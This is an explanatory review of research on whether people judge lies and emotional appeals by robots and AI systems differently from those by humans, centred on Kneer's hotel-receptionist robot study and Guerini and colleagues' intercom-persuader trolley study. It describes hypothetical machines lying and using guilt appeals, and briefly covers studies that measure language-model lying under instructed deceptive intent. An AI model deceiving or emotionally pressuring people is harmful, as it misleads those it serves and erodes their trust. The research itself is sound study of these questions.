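# Whether people judge deception by machines more or less harshly than deception by humans

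## What counts as a lie, an emotional appeal and an agent-type effect

Moral psychology is the study of how people decide what is wrong and whom to blame, including what information they use. Most of its experiments concern human wrongdoers, but over roughly the past decade researchers have also put machines (robots, chatbots and other software agents) in the wrongdoer's place to see whether people's judgements change. Some of this work concerns deception and other questionable ways of influencing people.

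*Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) presented American adults with two versions of a story set in a London hotel. The manager, Mary, does her paperwork on Monday afternoons and does not want visitors. When a guest comes to the reception desk and asks to speak to her, Ken, who has worked at the hotel for several years, thinks that she is in her office but tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. In the other version, a robot that runs on artificial intelligence and makes its own decisions takes Ken's place. It has the same information about Mary's Mondays and gives the guest the same answer. The idea came from Japanese hotels that had begun to staff their reception desks with robots. The two versions allow a comparison of how people judge the same falsehood when it comes from a human and when it comes from a robot.

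Kneer uses "agent type" to mean whether a human or a machine performs an act. An agent-type effect is a difference in moral judgement that comes from changing the agent type while the act stays the same. To look for one, researchers have to specify the act and the kind of judgement, and both are hard to define.

### Lies, honest mistakes and misleading truths

In a 1981 article on the English word *lie*, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that in a clear case of lying, the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener. They treated these three features as describing a prototype, the best example of a category, so a statement with only two of them might still be a lie, though a less clear one.

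They tested this with eight very short stories, one for every combination of features present and absent. Readers said whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree, and the two answers together gave a score from 1 (surely not a lie) to 7 (surely a lie). Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, put lightly adapted versions of the stories to Indonesian speakers and analysed 102 responses:

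| Story | Statement false? | Speaker believes it false? | Speaker intends to deceive? | Mean score, Indonesian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who has eaten a cake says that he has not | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.89 |
| A guest praises a dismal party, not expecting the hostess to believe it | Yes | Yes | No | 5.25 |
| A boy hides a trip to the video game kiosk by saying he will pass a shop, unaware that the shop has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 5.05 |
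| A nurse confuses two charts and names the wrong operation | Yes | No | No | 4.59 |
| A girl says she is sick to avoid a test, and turns out to be sick | No | Yes | Yes | 3.27 |
| A woman hides a meeting with her ex-boyfriend by saying, truly, that he has been ill | No | No | Yes | 3.22 |
| An employee calls in sick on match day and turns out to be really ill | No | Yes | No | 1.63 |
| A chess player says, truly, that someone else moved the pawn | No | No | No | 1.24 |

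According to Kneer's summary of the original results, the speaker's disbelief was the strongest predictor of whether English speakers judged a statement a lie, and actual falsity was the weakest. About seven in ten of Coleman and Kay's participants saw a lie where the speaker tried to deceive with a statement she believed false but that was actually true. Adha's respondents showed nearly the opposite pattern, rating every false statement higher than every true one. They rated even the nurse's honest mistake above the midpoint, whereas American, Arab and Hungarian respondents in earlier studies gave it between 1.94 and 2.97. So the question "Did Ken lie?" may not measure the same thing in every language. Kneer's participants were native English speakers, who usually understand a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false, typically made in order to deceive.

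The word "typically" allows for bald-faced lies. In Kneer's example, Sally leaves the office party with her lover and announces that she will just drop her at home. Everyone present knows about the affair, so Sally can hardly hope to deceive anyone. Most people still call such remarks lies, although they also tend to think the speaker intends to deceive.

Two of the three features are facts about the speaker's mind, which makes them harder to apply to machines. Kneer argues that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a machine can hold a representation, classify it as false and have goals, even if we don't assume it has a rich inner life. Whether ordinary people see it that way depends on mind attribution, meaning the beliefs, intentions and feelings they ascribe to an agent. Kneer's story leaves little doubt about belief, since it describes what Ken "knows" and "thinks" in the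 same words for the man and the robot, but readers have to infer that Ken intends to deceive.

A false statement is an honest error when the speaker believes it and doesn't intend to deceive, as with the nurse. A reception robot would make the same kind of error if its calendar were out of date and it told a guest in good faith that Mary had gone out. The guest would still end up with a false belief, but nobody would have lied.

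Deception is broader than lying, since it means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief by any means, including true statements. The original ex-boyfriend story appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition, Mary is misleading John without lying to him, because she believes what she says. According to the encyclopedia, "deceive" in the strict sense is a success verb and "lie" is not, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but deceives no one. To separate attempt from success, Kneer asked whether Ken intended to deceive the guest and, as a separate question, whether he actually did. In another version of Ken's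 story, Mary has slipped out on an errand without his knowledge, so the guest leaves with a true belief.

Philosophers distinguish quite sharply between lying and misleading. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* describes a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son in good health yesterday but knows that he has since been killed. Answering "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would only mislead. One sign of the difference is that, after the second answer, the doctor could later insist without contradicting herself that she had claimed only to have seen him the day before.

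Whether ordinary speakers call a misleading remark a lie may depend on how plainly a story states the speaker's intention. Viebahn recounts a study by Weissman and Terkourafi in which participants judged fifteen remarks that implied something the speaker did not believe, and on average considered only two to be lies. When Wiegmann reran the stories and spelled out that the speaker wanted the hearer to believe the false claim, the count rose to nine. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, tested fourteen such stories on 400 people and likewise suggest that the traditional definition may be too narrow for the everyday concept. This could complicate comparisons between humans and machines, because if a story is vague about the intention, readers have to infer it, and they may do so differently for a robot.

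### Appeals to feeling

An emotional appeal is an attempt to persuade by stirring the listener's feelings, such as pride or guilt. Suppose that Ken, instead of inventing an absence, had begged the guest to have a heart and leave Mary in peace for one afternoon. His plea would be neither true nor false. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, lying requires a statement, and exhortations and questions are not statements. They can still deceive, as Ken's plea would if it left the guest thinking Mary was exhausted when she was only bored.

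Some people would object to the plea even if it were sincere, because it appeals to the guest's guilt. That objection is different from objecting to a lie, and agent type may not affect both in the same way. An emotional display differs from both because the speaker expresses a feeling as its own. If the robot said that it would be heartbroken to disturb Mary, it would be describing itself, perhaps falsely.

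### Four questions about one act

A reader of the hotel story can make at least four judgments about Ken: whether Ken lied, whether the answer was acceptable, how much Ken is to blame, and whether to believe Ken next time. Studies often fail to separate these judgments, which can differ. For example, many people would say that the doctor who tells the dying woman "He's fine" is lying and is right to do so.

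Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, clears up much of the confusion by distinguishing moral acceptability, blame and wrongness. Moral acceptability, which some studies call permissibility, is a judgement about whether an act may be done. It applies to intentional actions, often ones nobody has performed yet, and people mostly treat it as a yes-or-no matter. Blame is directed at the agent and comes in degrees. People decide how much to blame an agent by considering whether the agent caused the outcome and meant to, what reasons the agent had, and whether the agent could have prevented it. Wrongness is the judgement that someone has intentionally broken a moral norm.

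These distinctions show up in data, though not always. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. Malle and colleagues asked some participants whether switching was permissible, and 65% said it was. If "wrong" were the opposite of "permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called the switch wrong, but 49% did. However, O'Hara and colleagues found in 2010 that people rated conduct very similarly whether they were asked how wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy it was. Malle suspects that the format of such studies made the answers more similar, since participants judged finished acts and used rating scales for everything. That seems plausible, but nobody had run the comparison that would settle it when Malle wrote.

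Malle's list of moral judgements does not include trust. The closest thing to it is an inference about character, which guides how people deal with someone in future and can differ from their judgement of the act. In one study, people thought stealing a dead chicken was more immoral than having sex with one, but saw the sex as a stronger sign of bad character. Trust in a machine may depend as much on whether its answers are usually right as on anything like character.

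An agent-type effect can appear in one judgement and be missing from another. Malle cites experiments in which people judged a human or a machine facing a moral dilemma. People blamed the two differently, in line with the different justifications they granted them, but gave similar judgements of what each *should* do. A study that asked only the "should" question would have found no agent-type effect. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes a trolley experiment in which participants rated the human's and the AI's decisions as equally wrong, but found the AI's action less permissible and more deserving of blame.

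Part of the explanation may be that some judgements depend more than others on the agent's mind. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that people give mental states different weight in judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment. If people are unsure what a robot believes or intends, that uncertainty would presumably matter most in the judgements that rely most on belief and intention.

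### How a vignette experiment isolates agent type

Kneer's study is a vignette experiment, in which participants judge a short written story whose details vary between groups. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) recommends this method when researchers want evidence about causes and need to keep other influences out. Real lies by humans and by machines differ in topic, stakes, tone and many other ways. In a vignette, the researcher holds all of these fixed and changes a phrase. A computer then assigns each participant at random to one version, so that people who distrust technology or are in a bad mood end up in every group in roughly equal numbers. If average blame differs by more than chance would produce, the changed phrase is the likely cause.

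Kneer varied both the agent type (human or robot) and whether Ken's statement was false or accidentally true, which made four versions. Comparing them shows whether agent type matters overall and whether it matters more when the statement is accidentally true.

However, the changed phrase can introduce unintended differences. Kneer describes the human Ken as "an experienced employee who has been working at the hotel for several years" and the robot Ken as "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence, which can take its own decision". Participants might respond to the human's work history or the robot's explicit autonomy. Strictly speaking, the experiment compares two descriptions, and participants have to imagine the machine.

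Researchers also have to choose between showing each participant one agent (a between-subjects design), as Kneer did, and showing both (a within-subjects design). Greenwald (1976) describes the trade-off in *Within-Subjects Designs*. Some people assign high blame to everyone, and comparing each person's two answers removes that variation, so showing both agents lets researchers detect the same difference with a smaller sample. But the first story affects how participants read the second. A participant who reads about human Ken and then robot Ken will almost certainly realize what the study is about, and may give matching answers to seem consistent, or different ones because the contrast seems to suggest that they should differ.

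Showing each participant only one agent avoids this, but Greenwald points out that a single condition is a context too. Someone who sees only the robot has to decide what "a lot of blame" means and might compare it with other robots, while someone who sees only the man compares him with other people. Both could circle 4 on a seven-point scale and mean different things. A between-subjects study is closer to the ordinary situation, in which a guest meets one receptionist. A within-subjects study is better for finding out whether people think, on reflection, that the two ought to be judged alike.

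### Why the agent might matter

There are good reasons to expect any of three results. People might judge the machine more harshly because they feel that machines have no business persuading anyone, least of all through falsehood or guilt. They might judge it less harshly because they see no malice in it. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that people suspect humans of bad intentions in cases where they do not suspect machines, and Kneer raises the possibility that a robot is not an appropriate target of blame. Or they might judge both alike because they care about the act, and the guest receives the same false answer whether Ken is a human or a machine.

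## Whether people call a machine's false statement a lie and blame the machine for it

According to Viebahn, philosophers widely accept that lying requires asserting something one believes to be false. If a machine has no beliefs or cannot assert anything, it cannot lie, and people who say that robot Ken lied are mistaken about robots.

### Doubts about belief, intention and assertion

Philosophers had raised the question by 1961, when Daya Krishna's article "'Lying' and the Compleat Robot" appeared. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made it more pressing. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, contrasts the standard definition of deceiving, which requires belief and intention, with the objection that language models have neither and merely predict the next piece of text.

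Tiehen reaches a similarly sceptical conclusion in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, arguing that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. Tiehen considers theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, to be a causal theory, and concludes that the models lack it and so cannot perform speech acts. If so, a chatbot's false sentence would not be a lie, because lying is a speech act.

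Another doubt is about accountability. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses an argument by Butlin and Viebahn that AI systems might produce well-formed claims without asserting them. They hold that an agent can assert only if the people it talks to can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. Chatbots partly meet this requirement, since people can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and human ratings of its credibility help to shape its behaviour during training. But Butlin and Viebahn think that even advanced chatbots fail a further condition, which concerns what losing credibility means for the speaker. If they are right, the problem presumably extends to blame, because it is unclear what blaming a speaker achieves when nothing counts as a penalty for that speaker.

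Other philosophers think the sceptics' conclusion is premature. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) calls recent arguments that language models cannot have beliefs misguided, and treats the question as empirical. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, sets a fairly low minimum requirement for the capacity to deceive, which is that a system can at least produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. The goals and representations that Kneer attributes to robots roughly match the two parts of an intention: a desire or similar attitude towards an outcome, and some awareness of bringing it about. In an earlier preprint, Kneer grants that these may be only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", and says the central question is whether those are enough.

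Researchers who test language models have mostly gone ahead without waiting for an answer. One of the lie detectors in *Did you lie?* (2026) is a language model with instructions to judge whether an AI assistant lied. The instructions go by what the assistant believes, so an accidentally true statement can still be a lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates lying from hallucination, in which a model produces falsehoods without any aim of misleading, and defines

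P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent),

where P(truth) is the probability that the model gives a correct answer. A model that still answers correctly 20% of the time under a lying intent would score 0.8. The intent comes from the researchers, who either tell the model to mislead or give it a role that rewards misleading, such as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. That makes lying measurable, but a sceptic could reply that the only intention in the experiment belongs to the experimenters.

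In *AI gossip*, Krueger and Osler (2025) mention recent arguments that chatbot falsehoods are "bullshit" in the philosophical sense (text produced without concern for whether it is true) rather than lies or honest errors.

Kneer replies to the sceptics that psychologists needn't settle any of this first, because people's everyday understanding of minds determines how they judge and treat robots, whether or not robots have intentions under a demanding theory. He cites work by Banks in which people reasoned about robots' mental states much as they did about humans' in standard theory-of-mind tests, though they were unwilling to say outright that robots have minds. People seem to treat language models similarly. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, observe that many people feel compelled to respond to these models as if they had inner lives like ours.

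This reply works for predicting judgements, but it can't show that the judgements are correct, because a large majority saying that a robot lied is evidence only of what that majority thinks. Philosophers were still asking in 2025 whether artificial agents can lie or whether that takes "a full-fledged human agent", as in the call for a conference at the University of Graz in PhilEvents' *CFP*.

### The hotel experiment

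Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He preregistered the study, meaning that he recorded his plan before collecting the data. As planned, he excluded people who failed an attention check or a comprehension question, answered in under ten seconds or were not native English speakers, which left 333 participants with an average age of 42. The study came out in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so participants had to interpret "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence" using what they knew of robots at the time.

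Each participant read one of the story's four versions, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest and whether he deceived the guest. For the comprehension check, they also said whether his statement was true or false. They rated the blame he deserved from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a lot).

| Participants who said that Ken | Human, false claim | Robot, false claim | Human, accidentally true claim | Robot, accidentally true claim |
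|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Kneer reports the figures for lying as percentages. The other two rows are calculated from his regression coefficients. The same calculation reproduces his published percentages for lying.

When the claim was false, more than nine in ten participants said that Ken lied, with no meaningful difference between Ken the man and Ken the robot. When the claim was accidentally true, most still called it a lie, even though fewer than one in five thought the guest had been deceived. So people are willing to say that a robot, like a human, can lie with a true statement and without deceiving anyone.

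Average blame ratings were also similar for the man and the robot. Kneer analysed the ratings with an analysis of variance, whose F statistic compares the differences between group averages with the spread of answers within groups. F is usually around 1 or below when there are no real differences. For agent type it was 0.277 (p = .599), which is no sign of an effect, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that the two drew equal blame. Whether the claim was true mattered much more (F = 16.52, p < .001). Ken got less blame when his claim turned out to be true, though he had no way of knowing that it would. Philosophers call this moral luck, and the robot benefited from it about as much as the man did (F = 0.011, p = .916 for the interaction between agent type and truth).

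Kneer calls the findings "loud and clear", and for the plainly false claim that seems fair.

### When the lie happens to be true

When the claim was accidentally true, 97% of participants thought that the human, Ken, intended to deceive the guest, compared with 78% for the robot. The difference is statistically significant (p < .001), with an effect size, phi, of .28 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Kneer reports this difference but still concludes that people ascribe such intentions equally to robots and humans. In his preprint, he describes the interaction as mattering "but little" because a large majority ascribed the intention in every version. That is true, but about one participant in five did not ascribe it to the robot, compared with almost none for Ken.

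This result is hard to interpret because Ken's state of mind is the same whether or not Mary has left. He thinks she is in her office and tells the guest otherwise, and an errand he doesn't know about can't change what he meant to do. One would therefore expect the same answers about intention whether the claim is false or true. Instead, the figure for the man rose from 83% for the false claim to 97% for the true one, while the robot's fell from 85% to 78%. In the preprint, only the man's change was significant. So the gap may owe as much to people being unusually confident about the man's intention as to any reluctance to attribute one to the robot. Perhaps the words "unbeknownst to Ken" make readers think harder about what Ken believes, and they find it easier to imagine a man's thoughts than a robot's, but this is a guess that the experiment wasn't designed to test.

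Exclusions may also have contributed. The analysis included 190 people who read the false claim but only 143 who read the accidentally true one. Random assignment should have put about 200 in each group, so most of the excluded participants had probably read the true version. They were presumably excluded because they didn't realize that Ken's statement was true. The participants who remained in that group had followed a small plot twist, and they may not be typical.

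Chance is a less plausible explanation. Kneer tested whether agent type and truth interacted for four judgements, and the interaction for intention had a p-value of .006. Multiplying that by four to allow for the number of tests gives .024, which is still below the usual .05 threshold.

It is less clear whether people were more likely to say that Ken lied when he was a human (75%) than when he was a robot (64%). From the same data, the preprint reports this difference as "just about significant" (p = .038) and the journal article as non-significant (p = .125). In the preprint, Kneer tested the robot's 64% against a fixed value of 75%, as though the human figure were exact, but that figure also comes from a sample and could easily have been a few points higher or lower. The journal article uses a better test, which allows for uncertainty in both groups. The eleven-point gap could be real or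 due to chance. Kneer thinks that the difference in perceived intention probably explains it.

If so, and if blame depends partly on intention, as Malle holds, participants should have blamed the robot slightly less in the accidentally true version. They didn't, at least not detectably. Most participants still thought the robot intended to deceive, and a minority's doubts may not have been enough to change the average, particularly for such a slight offence.

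### What participants did not have to decide

The story states what Ken knows and thinks, so participants did not have to decide whether a robot can believe anything. It also describes the robot as autonomous, which removes one common reason for refusing to blame a machine, and Kneer gave the robot a man's name and the pronoun "he". Someone who doubts that robots think would have had to set that doubt aside to follow the story.

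Kneer's story specifies Ken's belief so that the man's act and the robot's can be compared. If the belief had been left open and people had called only the man a liar, nobody could tell whether they were excusing the robot for lying or merely assuming that its calendar was out of date. Specifying the belief also narrows the finding. People call a false statement a lie when it comes from a robot that thinks and decides, but this doesn't show how readily they would credit a robot with thinking and deciding.

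Outside a vignette, whoever judges a machine's statement has to infer what the machine believed. The judge model in *Did you lie?* does this using any reasoning the assistant wrote before answering, inconsistencies between that reasoning and the answer, and reasonable assumptions about what such a model should know. Ordinary users often have much less evidence. *Deception detection in educational AI*, a study of Japanese pupils and robots, points out that showing a robot told an outright lie requires evidence of what it knew, and that robots lack the bodily cues people look for in one another. A hotel guest who discovers that the robot was wrong would probably suspect a fault before a lie.

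Describing a robot as having a mind may also lead people to blame it more. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who perceive a mind in an AI are more likely to blame it. If Kneer's wording described the robot as having about as much of a mind as the man, one would expect people to blame the two roughly equally.

The intention to deceive was the only mental state Kneer did not stipulate, and people ascribed it differently to the man and the robot. This fits the suspicion that stipulating mental states hides differences in how people judge humans and machines, but only loosely, because the difference disappeared when the claim was plainly false. In other settings, people refuse to ascribe intentions to machines. Kneer mentions experiments he ran with Mikalonytė in which people accepted a painting made by an AI as art but would not say that the AI wanted to make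 a painting, believed it was making one or did so intentionally.

The yes-or-no format could also conceal some hesitation, because participants who thought the robot lied only in a manner of speaking had no way to say so. Kneer's work with Stuart on robots and knowledge partly addresses this. When they let people choose a weaker option, with "knowledge" in quotation marks, most declined it and said that the robot knew in the ordinary sense. Offering the same choice for "lied" would be easy and would make the 92% figure considerably more informative.

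### A small lie at one reception desk

Ken's lie does the guest very little harm. Receptionists often falsely tell callers that the boss is out, and many people regard this as part of the job. Kneer deliberately avoided lies told for the listener's own good, such as those of a rehabilitation robot that exaggerates a patient's progress, but the lie he chose is close to ordinary politeness. If hardly anyone thinks that such a lie deserves much blame, the blame given to the man and the robot can't differ much.

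For more serious wrongs, people have judged humans and machines differently. In a study by Stuart and Kneer, described in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for choosing a fertilizer that polluted groundwater. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* found that people judged humans more harshly than AIs across a set of wrongs adapted from real encounters with AI. Neither result is about a lie like Ken's, so neither contradicts the hotel study. But they make it risky to assume that people would blame a robot and a human equally for lying about a medical test or someone's savings.

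The study is also limited by its use of a single story. With 333 participants, Kneer can be fairly confident about how people like them judge this receptionist, but even a larger sample wouldn't show how they would judge a salesman or a nurse. People may hold all receptionists to the standards of the job, whether human or robot. Kneer called for replications with other scenarios and methods, including pictures of more and less humanlike robots and laboratory experiments with physical ones.

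### Extensions since 2021

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication with adults, whether with a language model instead of the robot, in another culture or with a more harmful lie. The closest extension, Peretti, Manzi and colleagues' (2023) *Can a robot lie? Young children's understanding of intentionality beneath false statements*, compared how five- and six-year-olds judged a human and NAO, a small humanoid robot. In the videos, the human or the robot spreads jam on a slice of bread and later tells someone that the bread is good to eat. The speaker has seen a cockroach on the bread in the lie version, but had their back turned and missed it in the mistake version. The children said whether the speaker had lied or made a mistake, and whether the speaker was naughty.

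The children were reluctant to say that the robot had lied, and they found its behaviour more acceptable. Peretti and colleagues suggest that children could attribute the robot's actions to whoever programmed it. They also conclude that the children saw the robot as an intentional agent. This is hard to reconcile with the children's reluctance to call it a liar, unless they thought the intention was somebody else's.

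Kneer's adults were told what the robot believed, while these children had to work out what it knew from what it had seen. That may be why the adults judged robots and humans alike, but the studies also differed in other ways. Children of this age are still learning to tell lies from mistakes, and the lie about the bread could make someone ill. A much better test would be to show adults the cockroach video with and without a narrator who explains what the robot thinks.

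Kneer now leads an international project on what people expect from conversations with AI. According to *NIHAI*, a summary from HERA, the European research network that supports it, the project's studies comparing chatbots with human speakers and a review of deceptive "dark moves" in conversations with AI are still in preparation. The University of Graz has described a preliminary result from a study of more than 3,000 people, who imagined asking at an airport which gate their flight to Paris leaves from and hearing "Gate 42". When a human gave this answer for a good reason, because the flight normally leaves from there, participants considered the exchange successful even if the answer was wrong. They accepted a chatbot's answer only if it was true.

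Here people judge the machine less favourably than the human. But the finding concerns honest errors and whether communication succeeded, so it doesn't show whether people would call a chatbot's deliberate falsehood a lie or how much they would blame it. Kneer adds that people lose all trust in a chatbot when they realise it may be giving false information deliberately, but the university's account includes no figures for this or for the comparison with humans.

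Research on real chatbots has so far addressed somewhat different questions. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined how people perceive deceptive output from ChatGPT. The study found that users grew more cautious after encountering it, and that their views on who was responsible varied with education and with how often they thought such deception happened. It didn't compare ChatGPT with a person, so it can't show whether people would have judged a human source the same way.

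Kneer's project may provide cross-cultural evidence. It runs from 2025 to 2028 and will look at differences between languages and cultures, according to the University of Zurich's *Norms of Assertion in Linguistic Human-AI Interaction*. The accidentally true version of Ken's story would be especially interesting to repeat in Indonesia, where Adha's respondents mostly did not regard a true statement as a lie even when the speaker believed it false. They might therefore say that neither the human Ken nor the machine Ken lied.

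## Whether lies and emotional appeals are more acceptable from a human or a machine persuader

Kneer asked whether Ken had lied and how much he was to blame, but not whether the lie was acceptable or whether Ken had a better way to get rid of the guest. Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014) covered both points in an older paper, *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* Their experiment compared lies with plain arguments and emotional appeals, delivered by either a human or a machine. The stakes were also much higher than at the hotel, because somebody would die whether or not the persuasion worked.

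Guerini and colleagues were interested in persuasive technology, meaning systems that try to change what people think or do. They pointed out that people can judge a persuader's message separately from what the listener then does. Most earlier work on the ethics of such systems had looked at what the listener does, but the researchers wanted to know which messages people would accept.

### A voice on the intercom

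The experiment used three versions of the trolley dilemma. In the bystander version, which Malle and colleagues also used, throwing a switch sacrifices one person to save five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a very large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. The numbers of dead and saved are the same, but in the surveys that Guerini and colleagues cite, between 77% and 90% of people accepted throwing the switch, and only 10% to 27% accepted the push. In the catastrophe version, the choice is again whether to push the large man, but the train is carrying a dangerous virus towards a bomb, and the explosion would start an epidemic that kills half the world's population. Most people find the push easier to accept in this version.

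Participants in this study judged a persuader, rather than the person who acts, as is usual in trolley studies. Alex is standing on the footbridge beside the large man when a voice from an intercom shouts at Alex to push him. The voice belongs either to the stationmaster or to an intelligent computer-based surveillance system. The study predates ChatGPT by about eight years, so participants probably imagined something like the station's security cameras with a voice attached, rather than a system that could discuss the decision with Alex.

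The voice delivers one of four messages. In the footbridge version they run as follows:

- The plain argument tells Alex to push the man, and explains that he will die but that his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five people.
- The appeal to pride repeats all of this and adds that Alex will become a hero.
- The appeal to guilt also repeats the argument, and adds that if Alex doesn't save the five, the guilt will last for the rest of Alex's life.
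- The lie drops the man's death. It claims that his weight will set off an electronic system that stops the trolley instantly, and that a fall from this height cannot kill him.

The two emotional messages only add a remark to the end of the argument and state the man's death just as plainly, whereas the lie changes the central fact of the case.

The participants were 124 psychology undergraduates at a university in northern Italy, three quarters of them women, with an average age of just under 21. Each judged all twelve combinations of dilemma and message but heard from only one persuader, either human or machine. The comparison between human and machine is therefore between two groups, with about 62 people in each if random assignment split them evenly. Because the stories are far-fetched, the researchers asked everyone to suspend disbelief, as if watching a fantasy film.

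After each story, participants answered one yes-or-no question. It began with a reminder that the persuader "wants to convince Alex to push the large man off the bridge" to rescue five others, and knows that one person will die as a result. The question was then: "is it morally acceptable that he/it use these words?" For the lie, the reminder rules out an honest mistake about how far a man can safely fall. The question is about the words, not the push, but participants may not have fully separated the two. They accepted 35% of the messages in the footbridge dilemma, compared with 47% in the bystander dilemma and 46% in the catastrophe, although the messages were much the same in all three.

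### The message mattered and the persuader did not

Overall, participants found 43% of the messages acceptable. In the table below, each pair of figures shows the share of "yes" answers for the two persuaders. The published table labels them only 1 and 2, but the text introduces the human first, which suggests that the first figure in each pair is for the human.

| Message | Bystander | Footbridge | Catastrophe | All dilemmas, both persuaders |
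|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | 69% / 62% | 38% / 49% | 67% / 63% | 57% |
| Lie | 57% / 67% | 41% / 40% | 59% / 63% | 55% |
| Appeal to pride | 43% / 46% | 33% / 38% | 33% / 30% | 37% |
| Appeal to guilt | 20% / 27% | 20% / 24% | 21% / 38% | 24% |

Agent type had no significant effect, on its own or in combination with the dilemma or the message. The two persuaders' overall acceptance rates were 40% and 45%. If the stationmaster's results are listed first, participants were slightly more willing to accept the machine's messages, in eight of the twelve comparisons. A five-point gap could easily be chance, but with groups of about 62, the study could also have missed a modest real difference. The paper reports test statistics only for significant effects, so it gives none for agent type.

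One entry in the table is probably wrong. It shows the two groups saying yes 69% and 62% of the time to the plain argument in the bystander dilemma, but another of the paper's tables gives a combined figure of 60%, which is impossible because it is lower than both. If 69% is a misprint for 59%, the paper's averages fit together much better, and the machine did worse in only three comparisons.

The choice of message, by contrast, made a large difference. Its Wald chi-squared statistic, which grows as the evidence for a difference gets stronger, was 81.5 (p < .001), compared with 31.7 for the choice of dilemma (also p < .001). Participants accepted the argument and the lie at rates that did not differ significantly. They accepted both significantly more often than the appeal to pride, which they accepted more often than the appeal to guilt. The researchers had predicted the difference between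 pride and guilt, but the results did not support their prediction that participants would accept honest argument more often than lying.

The emotional appeals scored low even though each contains the whole of the plain argument. Telling Alex about becoming a hero lowered the message's score by 20 percentage points, and telling Alex about lifelong guilt lowered it by 33. Guerini and colleagues say they could not explain the role of negative emotions. Perhaps participants disliked the change of subject from the five people on the track to Alex's reputation and peace of mind. The remark about guilt is also rather like a threat. Someone could agree that Alex should push the man and still think it wrong to put that kind of pressure on a stranger who has a few seconds to decide.

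This result does not show that people find emotional appeals worse than lies in general. The study tested one appeal to pride and one to guilt, both made as part of a request to kill someone. People might have found an appeal to pity for the five workers much more acceptable.

Guerini and colleagues suggest that people were judging the act of persuasion more than the human or machine performing it. They think participants paid less attention to the persuader because Alex, not the persuader, decides what to do. They also mention the "media equation", an older theory about how people treat machines. The set-up may also have made the persuader less noticeable, since the human and the machine are both just a voice on an intercom, with no face, history or interests, and only a few words of a long story tell participants which of them is speaking. The researchers report no check that participants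 remembered which it was.

### Why lies did as well as arguments

In more than half of their answers, participants accepted a lie that tricks Alex into killing a man. A later paper, *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, 2016), explains this result by liability. When the persuader argues honestly, Alex decides to push the man knowing that the man will die, and carries much of the responsibility. When the persuader lies, Alex believes that nobody will die, so the liar is liable for the death. Some participants may have thought it more decent to take on that liability than to ask a stranger to become a killer.

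This is possible, but neither paper tested it. Participants judged acceptability, which Malle argues is different from blame, and were not asked who would be responsible for the man's death. A study could easily add that question. If the liability explanation is right, people should hold the persuader more responsible, and Alex less, when the persuader lies rather than tells the truth.

A simpler possible explanation is that the lie is the only one of the four messages in which Alex is told that nobody will die. An honest persuader shouts that the man will die and that Alex should push him anyway, which is dreadful to hear. The lie spares Alex from knowingly choosing the man's death, although Alex will learn the truth when the man dies. Participants may have responded to this kindness, or simply to the milder wording, without thinking about liability.

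The persuader in the dilemma also has a good end, which is to save five lives or, in the catastrophe, half of humanity. *Are liars ethical* (2014), which reports three studies, found that participants considered people who lied to benefit others more moral than people who told the truth. That helps to explain why so many of the Italian students would accept a lie. But all four messages serve the same good end, so it can't explain why the lie did as well as the argument while the emotional appeals did so much worse. Something about the lie itself must also matter, such as its reassurance or its effect on who is liable. A lie that admits the large man will die but exaggerates how many people his death will save would be a useful test, because it would serve the same end without the reassurance.

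The averages of 57% and 55% are close partly because some participants preferred honesty and others preferred the lie, and these preferences roughly cancelled out. Guerini and colleagues found this split using a form of principal component analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying tendencies behind many separate answers. The strongest tendency was to accept or reject persuasion in general, because people who accepted one message were likelier to accept most of the others. The second was that, among people equally ready to accept persuasion in general, those who accepted the lies were less likely to accept the arguments, and vice versa.

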